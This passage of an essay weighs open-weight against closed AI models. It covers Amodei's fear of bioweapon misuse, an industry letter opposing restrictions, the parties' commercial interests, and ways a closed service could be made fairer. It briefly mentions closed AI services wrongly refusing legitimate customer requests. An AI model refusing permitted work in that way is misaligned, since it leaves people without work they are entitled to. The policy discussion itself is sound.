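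In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

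Hugging Face's experience doesn't settle this, because it concerns software, which a defender can often repair within days. Amodei's example doesn't show that open models are dangerous in general, either. Both sides could be right about different subjects, which is a reason to decide model by model. Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. The letter also favours protections based on demonstrated harms, but it doesn't call for mandatory tests.

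Companies on both sides of the argument have commercial interests in it. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Hugging Face and Crusoe, which benefit when more people run open models. OpenAI also signed, less than three months after it began closing its own tuning service. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

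A closed service could reduce some of these drawbacks while keeping its controls. Letting customers appeal to a person would correct many wrong refusals, and approved access for security teams might have made Hugging Face's switch unnecessary. Longer notice would reduce dependence but not end it. The company's private power is harder to reduce because it both writes the rules and decides the appeals, unless a regulator or court can overrule it.

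OpenAI could end the clinics' dependence on it by giving them the weights of their tuned GPT-4.1 when it retires the base model. This would probably add little to what an attacker could do, because stronger open-weight models already exist. But it would expose the model's design to competitors, and OpenAI could never correct or disable the copy. OpenAI has not offered to do this.
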